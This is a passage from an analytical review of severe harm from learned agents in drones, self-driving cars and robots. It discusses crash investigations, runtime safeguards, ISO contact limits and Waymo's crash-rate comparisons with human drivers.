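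Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That is generous, because at that wind speed one flight in twenty failed to get past a single tree. Twenty successes in still air are also weak evidence of safety, since a drone that fails 14 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing all twenty flights. For a more versatile drone, the researchers planned extra training in progressively stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they have not published the results. They acknowledge that their tests may miss rare failures and that real flights may reveal problems their simulator cannot reproduce.

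Death or injury comes first on the list of losses, but the tests involved only trees. At 15 metres per second, a real Crazyflie, which weighs about 27 grams, would carry roughly 3 joules of energy, while a five-kilogram delivery drone would carry about 560. The same wrong turn could bruise someone or fracture their skull, depending on the drone, and the analysis identifies the wrong turn but doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

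### What is known about reinforcement learning in deployed cars

Self-driving cars have caused deaths, so they are a better test of whether severe harm comes mainly from the system around the agent. But companies disclose little about how they train the software that drives on public roads, so we can learn little from these cars about reinforcement learning itself.

Driving software has to detect objects, predict how they will move, choose a path and control the car. Reinforcement learning is best suited to choosing the path, while developers usually train object detectors on labelled images. In research published by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, engineers trained a driving policy to imitate people and then improved it with reinforcement learning. They tested the policy in simulation, so the work doesn't show what software Waymo's taxis run.

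Other descriptions are vaguer. According to Raji and Dobbe, Tesla collects data from cars it has sold, trains new models on that data and updates all its cars together. Uber paid test drivers to gather data over thousands of miles. A company could use such data for reinforcement learning, but also to train an object detector or to copy human drivers. No official account of the incidents below attributes the event to reinforcement learning. The incidents are evidence about automated driving in general, and about the people and equipment that a learned driving policy would depend on.

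It also matters who was responsible for driving. SAE International, an engineering association, defines levels of automation that US investigators use. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains fully responsible. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set areas or conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2, and Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Tesla added "Supervised" after regulators and car experts complained that the old name was misleading, Fortune (2026) reports. In Uber's test car, software drove and an employee had to monitor the software.

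### Crashes with a person at the wheel

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night when Uber's car hit her. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the car combined radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but still did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had not programmed the software to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to investigation documents covered by Fortune (2019). Better sensors alone would not have fixed this gap in the design.

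The second failure concerned the brakes. Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The feature delayed any planned braking for a full second while it alerted the operator, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency brake were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

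The delay, a feature meant to make the ride smoother, probably made the crash much worse. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 kilometres per hour), a speed at which it travels about 17 metres in a second. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, full braking one second earlier would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 kilometres per hour, or about 33 if the brakes had needed a fifth of a second to take effect. These are estimates, but in both cases the car would have struck her with less than a third of the energy.

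The third failure was the operator's. According to the NTSB, she had been looking down towards her phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Even an alert driver may need more than a second to react, so when she looked up she had almost no chance of preventing the collision.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Uber crash as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. Raji and Dobbe write that it declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, but the NTSB listed the company's failings, including inadequate assessment of safety risks, as contributing factors. The crash still supports the wider point that the system around the agent contributes to severe harm, because Uber's managers could check recordings of how operators behaved but rarely did.

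On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Three days later, the Associated Press reported in *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) that the driver had told police he was using Tesla's automated driving technology, and that its role in the crash was unclear.

According to the NTSB's first findings, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why he pressed the pedal.

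These preliminary findings don't justify counting the Katy death as a failure of the driving software to control its speed. They indicate that the driver's own input sent the car to a deadly speed, whereas the driver in Williston failed to intervene. The Katy death may still be relevant to the wider system, because an STPA analyst would treat the driver's input as a control action too and ask whether the car should have limited it. Investigators have not yet answered that question.

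The Associated Press counts 46 special investigations over the past decade by NHTSA, the road safety regulator, into crashes of Teslas that were using driver assistance or self-driving technology. At least one person died in more than a dozen of those crashes. The count includes the Katy crash, which shows that it does not measure how many crashes the software caused.

### A fallback action that made an injury worse

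A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it needs a fallback action for when it detects a problem. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her. After stopping, it tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

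Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road. Here the taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as an impact from the side, so the taxi pulled over, which was far more dangerous than staying still. The policy may have had little chance to avoid the first impact, which began with another driver's mistake, but the dragging happened only because the taxi then pulled over. Cruise later recalled its software to change this behaviour.

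*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) had already separated these stages in an outline safety argument for a learning system. A developer would have to show that the system's normal configuration is safe, that it can change its behaviour safely, that it has a safe state to fall back on, and that the move into that state is safe. Cruise's taxi failed on the last condition, because a car parked at the kerb is harmless but getting there was dangerous.

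A simulator that reset at the first impact would have recorded one collision and left out that move. Bragg and Habli don't test their argument on a working agent or specify what evidence would prove each claim.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

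Waymo's explanation to the regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), fits the view of Raji and Dobbe well. The software already had a feature to keep the taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. It then sometimes calculated that a taxi waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the taxi forward to get out of the way. The older feature had not caused this problem before the release. Engineers who tested only that feature or only the new prediction method could easily have missed the danger.

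All 3,067 cars in the recall had the fault, because they shared the software. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September and began installing a correction on 5 November. NPR cites a regulator's figure of 2 million miles a week for the fleet, so the taxis would have driven roughly 12 million miles between those dates. Nobody was hit. Waymo argued that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That may have reduced the danger, but a car has little room to brake when a child steps out from behind a bus.

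Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November, but on 12 January 2026 another of its taxis passed a school bus in Austin, for a different reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The taxi stopped and prompted a remote assistance worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

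The taxi stopped correctly and sent the right question to a worker whose job was to help the software. The worker's wrong answer led the taxi to drive past the children. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and do not explain why the worker got it wrong. The case shows that adding a person to the system can introduce a new way for it to fail.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The correction may have been incomplete, or later cases may have had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote workers. Closer attention from schools may also have produced more reports. Waymo told Reuters (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*) that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March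 2026. Police don't see every violation, so the lack of citations is limited evidence that the problem has gone.

Bragg and Habli distinguish lagging indicators, such as past accidents, from warning signs that a system is moving towards an unsafe state. The school bus cases are warning signs by that distinction. They caused no injuries, but they revealed a hazard that could kill a child and gave Waymo and the regulator time to act.

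### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, between two stopped vehicles. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but still struck her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

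Waymo says the taxi had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). If that is right, braking removed about seven-eighths of the taxi's kinetic energy and probably prevented a serious injury. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include an impact speed.

It is harder to say whether the taxi should have been going more slowly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the taxi showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but about 12 metres earlier the taxi would have been in a 15 mph zone.

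Going by Waymo's own figures, this small difference seems to have mattered. With steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance travelled. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph reduces it by only 15² = 225 and so takes less distance. A taxi braking equally hard from the same point at 15 mph would therefore have stopped just before it reached the girl. The reported speeds are approximate and the margin is small, so this calculation cannot settle the investigation.

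If investigators find fault with the speed, the failure will be an ordinary driving decision made before the emergency began. It could have happened even if every sensor and brake worked. Choosing a speed near a school is the kind of decision a learned policy might make.

### When the policy is the part that failed

One objection to emphasising the agent's surroundings is that the policy is also part of the system and can be the part that fails. Herzberg might have survived if either Uber's software had recognised her in time or the operator had been watching the road instead of a phone. Both failures were needed for the death, and calling one of them "the cause" reflects which one the investigators thought people should have prevented.

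The reply is strongest for driverless cars. In a Level 2 car, a company can say the driver should have braked, but at Level 4 more depends on the car's own decisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, in which a taxi on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to drive through and slow down without stopping. The taxi detected the danger but chose the wrong action. The report gives loss of control as the possible result, which could be fatal at speed.

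The school bus fault has the same pattern. The taxis responded to the buses correctly at first and then gave too much weight to keeping out of their way. This resembles a misspecified reward, in which a minor goal outweighs the safety of a child. Waymo has not disclosed whether the priority came from training or from a rule an engineer wrote, and either could produce the same behaviour. The policy in the drone study was certainly trained by reinforcement learning, and it failed with no operator involved once the wind picked up, although only in a simulator.

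Perception failures can also contribute to severe harm. In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving because the system may not detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. A driver who gets no warning has less chance to correct the software, so the component's failure also weakens the human safeguard, and it makes little sense to blame only one of them.

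Defenders of the system view can answer that a company still decided to release each of these policies, and chose how much to test, how quickly to send an update to every car and how closely to monitor the results. That is true, but it makes the view hard to refute, because almost any failure of a policy then counts as a failure of the organisation. The view is more useful as the practical claim that changes around the policy would often prevent severe harm more reliably than changes to the policy itself. The Tempe and Cruise cases support this claim, since braking earlier or staying still would have greatly reduced the harm. The flooded-road cases don't support it, because the remedy there has to change what the car decides.

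The road record is not enough to establish which kind of change would save more lives overall, because investigators choose severe or alarming crashes and don't open an inquiry when an operator takes over in time. Of the events described here, the NTSB has determined a probable cause for Williston and Tempe, while its investigations of Katy, Santa Monica and the Austin school buses remain open. Comparisons with human crash rates don't settle the question either, because they measure only whether the whole system is safer than a human driver.

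The record contains even less information about reinforcement learning. Without knowing how the companies trained their software, nobody can attribute these injuries to reinforcement learning or treat the absence of such a finding as evidence that it is safe. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by disclosing which decisions a learned policy makes and how they trained it. They could also replay a recorded incident in simulation, first with a different policy and then with the original policy and a better safeguard, and compare the speed at impact.

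## The view that limits outside the policy can cap the harm, tested on robots

Many robot engineers would expect the better safeguard to perform better in that comparison. They can't predict everything a learned policy will do, so they limit what the robot can do under any policy. If an arm is too weak to break a finger, or a separate controller always stops it before it reaches anyone, the worst outcome should be mild whatever the policy commands.

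A weak motor stays weak even when the software fails, but a controller prevents harm only if it detects the danger in time and then acts more safely than the policy would have. Such a controller is a runtime safeguard, a mechanism separate from the policy that limits, replaces or stops the policy's actions during use.

### How a runtime safeguard works

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes a safeguard for simulated driving. It starts with a cost budget for the whole episode and turns the budget into a limit on each action:

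1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The safeguard estimates the action's cost from how close the car would come to other vehicles.
3. It divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, and tightens the resulting limit if traffic is dense or changing quickly.
4. If the cost is within the limit, the car carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the safeguard substitutes a fallback action, the available option with the lowest predicted risk.
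5. The safeguard subtracts the actual cost from the budget and starts again.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has 100 steps. The limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the car has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit drops to 2/50, or 0.04, and the safeguard rejects actions it would have allowed earlier. Across four simulated driving tasks, adding this safeguard to an already trained policy cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007.

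The method guarantees that every action the car carries out is within the limit at that moment, because the safeguard replaces any policy action that fails the test with one that passes. This assumes that a fallback action within the limit exists in every state, and that the safeguard estimates costs correctly. The remaining collisions may have happened because one of these conditions failed, or because an action that looked acceptable led to a crash a few steps later.

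On a road, the first assumption can easily fail. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, too close for it to stop, and there are vehicles on both sides, every available action ends in a collision. A safeguard could have prevented this only by slowing the car before the pedestrian stepped out. A fallback can also be the wrong choice when a better one exists, as when Cruise's taxi pulled over with a woman trapped underneath.

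### A walking robot with a recovery controller

A fallback may need to do more than stop the robot. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn to walk with a separate recovery controller as a backup. The controller's only task is to return the robot to a normal standing posture. It takes over when the robot leaves a "safe region" and hands control back once the robot returns.

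One of their simulated robots was Walker2D, a two-legged figure that moves forwards and backwards in a vertical plane. They measured how far it was from standing normally with the formula

distance = √[((height − 1.25) / 0.55)² + (tilt / 2)²]

Height is the torso's height in metres, and tilt is in radians. The distance is 0 when the walker stands normally and reaches 1 when it has fallen. By the end of training, the controller took over at a distance of 0.25, for instance when the torso was 11 centimetres too low and leaning by 17 degrees.

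The researchers compared training with each of three recovery controllers to training with none. Before training, they tested each controller in 200 situations where the walker was about to fall and recorded how often it prevented the fall. Each training run lasted 8 million steps.

| Recovery controller | Falls during training | Reward during training | Reward with the controller switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
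| None | 37,954 | 848 | 861 |
| Saves 97% | 9,634 | 636 | 260 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 | 40 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 | 41 |

The best controller prevented about three-quarters of the falls but reduced the reward by a quarter. The policy also came to depend on it. With the controller switched off, the policy earned less than a third of the reward of one trained without a controller. A developer who relies on such a safeguard therefore has to keep it working for as long as the robot is in use, because the policy alone may be worse than one trained without the safeguard.

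With the weaker controllers, the walker fell about three times as often as with none, although each had saved it more than half the time in the earlier test. They took over whenever the walker wobbled, often failed to save it, and left the policy little chance to learn to walk. Throughout training, the walker fell about once every 67 steps with the 72 percent controller, compared with about once every 211 steps without a controller.

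A good controller also has to take over at the right moment. An earlier version of the distance formula combined height and tilt without scaling them. With that formula, a walker that collapsed straight down never scored more than about 0.55, while the boundary of the safe region grew past that value during training. As a result, 61 percent of the falls with this version happened in episodes where the controller never took over, even though one of the controllers used in those runs could save the walker at least 96 percent of the time when called on.

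Results on other simulated robots were better. A version of the ant described earlier fell 866 times during training with the full method and about 37,600 times with ordinary training. When Daneshmand and colleagues tested the finished policies with the controller switched off, the ant fell 90 times with the policy trained using the full method and 939 times with the ordinary one, so policies do not always come to depend on the controller. However, training the recovery controller had already caused 17,723 falls. Counting those, the method only about halved the total.

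These falls all happened in simulation. The more important limitation for severity is that even the best controller made the walker fall less often but didn't soften any of its falls. This safeguard therefore lowers the probability of harm without capping how severe it can be.

### Emergency braking on a real robot

Engineers had already combined a safeguard with a learned policy on a physical robot. Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, a study from Apple, used a small robot that balances on wheels and drove it around an office. A person or a simple program steered, and the system corrected the commands when a collision looked likely. To decide when to brake, it looked ahead by

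reaction time + speed / (2 × maximum braking)

The braking limit was based on the time a robot moving at constant speed takes to cover its stopping distance, including a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. If the robot's predicted path hit an obstacle within that time, it braked as hard as it could. If the path hit something within twice that time, a policy trained by reinforcement learning proposed a correction, and a quick search compared 25 similar options and chose the best. The policy lost 35 points of reward whenever hard braking followed, so it could learn on the real robot from near misses instead of crashes.

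| Protection | Collisions in an hour on set routes | Collisions in ten minutes of trying to crash | Collisions in 30 meetings with a walking person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | not tested | not tested |
| Braking only | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Braking and a conventional search | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Braking and the learned policy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Full system | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The full system did best in all three tests, though the numbers are so small that a difference of one collision could be chance. Braking alone did poorly when a person walked straight towards the robot. The system treated obstacles as stationary, and a stopped robot may still be in the way of someone who keeps walking.

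Nobody was likely to get hurt in these trials, because the robot's low speed and small size limited the harm even when every other protection failed. At the robot's average speed of about half a metre per second, a 10-kilogram machine has just over one joule of kinetic energy.

### Contact limits for robots that work beside people

Engineers set similar physical limits for factory robots that share a workspace with people. The survey *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that ISO usually expresses safe operation as limits on force, speed, acceleration, energy transfer or space. ISO published its specification for these "collaborative" robots, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016.

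Under the specification, accidental contact with a robot must not cause pain or injury, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*. Researchers at the University of Mainz tested 29 areas of the body in a study with 100 people to find out at what point contact becomes painful.

The limits depend on whether the person can move away. In the text reproduced by Certifico, a publisher of technical standards, "quasi-static" contact means that the robot can clamp a body part against something, while in "transient" contact the body part can recoil. For the chest, the 2016 limit is 140 newtons when clamped, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and twice that in an impact. The specification models the chest as a spring with a stiffness k of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the largest permitted impact energy is

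E = F² / 2k = 280² / 50,000 ≈ 1.6 joules

An engineer can turn this into a speed limit:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here m₁ is the effective mass of the moving part of the robot and m₂ is the effective mass of the body part, which is 40 kilograms for the chest. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may hit the chest at up to about 0.63 metres per second. If the arm's effective mass is 80 kilograms, the limit falls to about 0.34 metres per second.

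This is the strongest case for limits outside the policy. The permitted energy is far below what it takes to break a rib, and the calculation is the same whether an engineer wrote the robot's program or training produced it. If the robot reliably stays within the limits, a bad policy can still make it waste time or drop a part, but a blow from the arm itself should do little harm.

Most of these numbers were provisional, according to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German institute for factory automation, because ISO had no complete set of verified limits when it published the specification. DIN, the German standards body, lists them in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. Fraunhofer IFF states in its slides that impacts to the head and neck are not allowed, so a speed limit does not replace the need to keep the arm away from a worker's face.

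The object a robot holds can be more dangerous than its arm. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked whether it would be acceptable for a force-limited robot to handle a knife. Even a gentle push with a blade can cut an artery. According to StandICT.eu's summary, a related technical report on testing warns against treating a force-limited robot as safe "out of the box", because the robot is only one component of the application.

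ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to AIPlusInfo, a technology website, the new edition moves collaborative operation into the part of the text that sets requirements. Compliance is still voluntary, although courts and regulators use the standard as a benchmark. The first part of the standard excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so it does not cover a humanoid that performs for a crowd.

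### Industrial robot deaths and the humanoid incidents of 2026

Robots had killed people long before they were trained with reinforcement learning. In January 1979, the arm of a parts-retrieval machine struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, later counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots that hit someone while moving under their own power, often during maintenance.

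Conventional industrial robots follow fixed rules and do the same thing each time, but these workers still died because they were within reach of a powerful machine when it moved. The deaths support the emphasis on energy and distance, since the machines were lethal without learning or a misspecified reward. They also show how separation can fail, because a fence keeps people away while the robot is working, but somebody has to go inside to repair it.

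Humanoid robots have a much milder record so far. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, June 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, a safeguard that detects only malfunctions would not have detected a problem. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably at a restaurant.

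Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes two more cases, both from September. In China, a humanoid kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was not hurt. If the remote was his only way to stop the robot, the first kick disabled the safeguard. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking movements until staff stepped in. The video does not show whether the robot was acting by itself. Its programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator could each explain the movements, so the case is poor evidence about learned policies.

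Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody who had been seriously hurt or killed by one. That is encouraging, but they gave no figure for the hours the robots had worked near people. Even a million such hours without a serious injury would be compatible with a true rate of up to about three per million hours. Some humanoids work behind barriers, and a clean record there is little evidence of how safe they would be in a crowd.

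### When cutting the power creates the hazard

An emergency stop is the simplest runtime safeguard, and it usually works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor. It cuts power to the motors, the brakes hold the joints and the arm stays where it is. But a two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance. If you cut the power to a humanoid, "it can fall over and crush you," said Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore.

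The energy is easy to estimate. A humanoid that weighs 80 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, has a potential energy of

mass × gravity × height = 80 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 700 joules

It releases slightly less in practice, because its centre of mass ends up some way above the floor. This is still about 400 times the 1.6 joules that the 2016 specification permits for a chest impact. If only 1 percent of the energy went into someone's chest, the impact would be more than four times the limit.

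The comparison needs some care, because the limit marks the onset of pain rather than serious injury, and much of the energy would go into the floor and the robot's own frame. Still, the top of a rigid 1.8-metre pole that topples from upright is moving at about 26 kilometres per hour when it hits the floor. If the pole starts with a lean of 5 degrees, it takes roughly 1.3 seconds to land. A worker kneeling with their back to the robot would have little chance to move, and a blow to the head could be fatal.

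Machinery standards allow gentler stops than an immediate power cut. A "category 1" stop halts the machine before removing the power, and a "category 2" stop leaves the power on. A humanoid could use either one to stay upright or sit down, but it would then depend on its balance controller. If that controller is a learned policy, the fallback works only when the policy does, which undermines the idea of a limit outside the policy. A separate recovery controller would help, but those Daneshmand and colleagues tested were also trained by reinforcement learning, and some made falls more common.

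The same difficulty affects safeguards with better sensors. Nvidia has announced a system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. It may well detect people more reliably than an older sensor could, but someone still has to decide how the robot should stop if a person appears while it is mid-stride.

### Controlled collapse, wheels and cages

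Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot that weighs almost exactly as much as the one in this example. Its founder, David Reger, says that after a fault the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, folds down onto itself. If the robot lowers its centre of mass to 0.45 metres before it tips over, the fall has only half the energy, and the robot lands closer to where it stood. But it needs working joints to fold in a controlled way, and Reger's own example of a fault is a knee that stops responding. The design would need tests with a failed knee and with no power at all.

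Other makers avoid legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says that the robot "will not fall". He is mostly right, but it depends on what the arms are carrying. A robot tips over when its centre of mass moves past the edge of its base. If the base is 60 centimetres wide and the centre of mass is 30 centimetres high, the robot has to tilt by 45 degrees before it tips over. Lifting a heavy box to a high shelf could raise the combined centre of mass to 60 centimetres and reduce that angle to about 27 degrees.

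A wheeled robot can also run into people. Cobot, which makes robots that push carts in hospitals, limits them to walking speed and gives them a weak grip. That rules out some of the worst injuries, but a collision at walking speed can still exceed the contact limits. If an 80-kilogram machine hit someone's chest at 1.4 metres per second with its full weight, the impact would have about 17 times the permitted energy. The robot would have to detect the person and slow down first, so it still needs a safeguard that reacts in time.

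Separating robots from people protects against both falls and collisions. Agility's humanoids already work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. A falling robot can't hit anyone outside if the barrier is strong enough or far enough away. But the robot then can't work beside people, which is much of the reason for giving it a human shape. Maintenance staff still have to enter the cage, as they did with older industrial robots.

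The rules for such machines are unfinished. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from a British manufacturing association, shows that a safety standard for robots with "actively controlled stability" was still a proposal in 2025. ISO had a committee draft by June 2026 and expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. Companies are therefore putting humanoids into workplaces about two years before there are agreed rules on the danger a falling robot may pose to people nearby.

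The published standard will not cover every use makers intend. It applies to industrial environments, which ISO defines in a related draft as workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access. Homes and street performances fall outside that definition. Some industrial uses will also have gaps, because DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the project to adopt the standard in Europe, excludes hazards related to underground use and explosive atmospheres. Noble Machines is developing a humanoid for construction sites, factories and mines, and argues that sending a robot into a hazardous place instead of a person can be the greatest safety feature of all. A mine operator who did this would have to assess the excluded hazards without guidance from the standard.

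## The view that agents should be judged by comparison with people

A fourth view of severe harm compares every agent with the people it would replace, just as sending a robot into a mine makes sense because the alternative is to send a miner. Human drivers speed, drive drunk and look at their phones, and doctors sometimes order the wrong dose. On this view, using an agent is an improvement if it causes fewer deaths and serious injuries than the people it replaces, even if some of its own failures are severe.

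### The cost of waiting for a perfect machine

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts 36,560 deaths on US roads in 2018. It puts the human fatal crash rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, with no improvement despite decades of better airbags, stability control and automatic braking. If automated cars drove a tenth of the miles and killed people at half the human rate, they would cause about 1,800 deaths a year and prevent another 1,800. The public would hear about the deaths, though nobody could identify the people who had been saved.

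Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people have for years expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human driving record. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

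The argument works only if the agent is safer than people, so researchers have to measure whether it is. They have compared the hazardous doses recommended by clinicians and by an agent called the AI Clinician, but driverless taxis have a much longer record in everyday use.

### Waymo's crashes by severity

Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods.

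| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77–85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |

Waymo shows its own intervals on charts. The intervals here are estimates based on the roughly 183, 80 and 3 Waymo crashes used to calculate the three rates, and they don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

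The last row, which matters most for severity, counts crashes in which police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. At the human rate, Waymo's taxis would have been in about 58 such crashes, but they were in 3. The true number may be higher, because Waymo lists a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. Even if three more cases were serious, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

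The figure for all injuries depends more on an assumption about unreported crashes. Waymo increases the human rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

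Waymo's own staff did this analysis, but outsiders can check much of it because the company publishes its mileage and identifies each crash in the federal records. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, preprint). Companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the regulator, while human drivers usually report only larger crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They also counted the "maybe" cases as crashes,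 which raises Waymo's crash rate relative to that of human drivers.

This left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but based on only two crashes.

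The smaller sample also leaves the risk to some groups of people uncertain. Waymo's taxis had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The true rate could therefore be much lower or much higher than the human rate. In Waymo's newer data, which cover more than five times the mileage, 9 crashes injured cyclists, compared with the 65 predicted by the benchmark.

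Two details make the injury figures harder to interpret. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, where crashes tend to be milder whoever is driving. The share for human drivers was about 8 percent, although the speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of their crashes. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had no one inside who could be injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

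Other critics argue that comparing new, heavily equipped taxis with an average fleet of older cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Insurance data weaken this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. The insurer Swiss Re produced that comparison together with Waymo, so it isn't independent.

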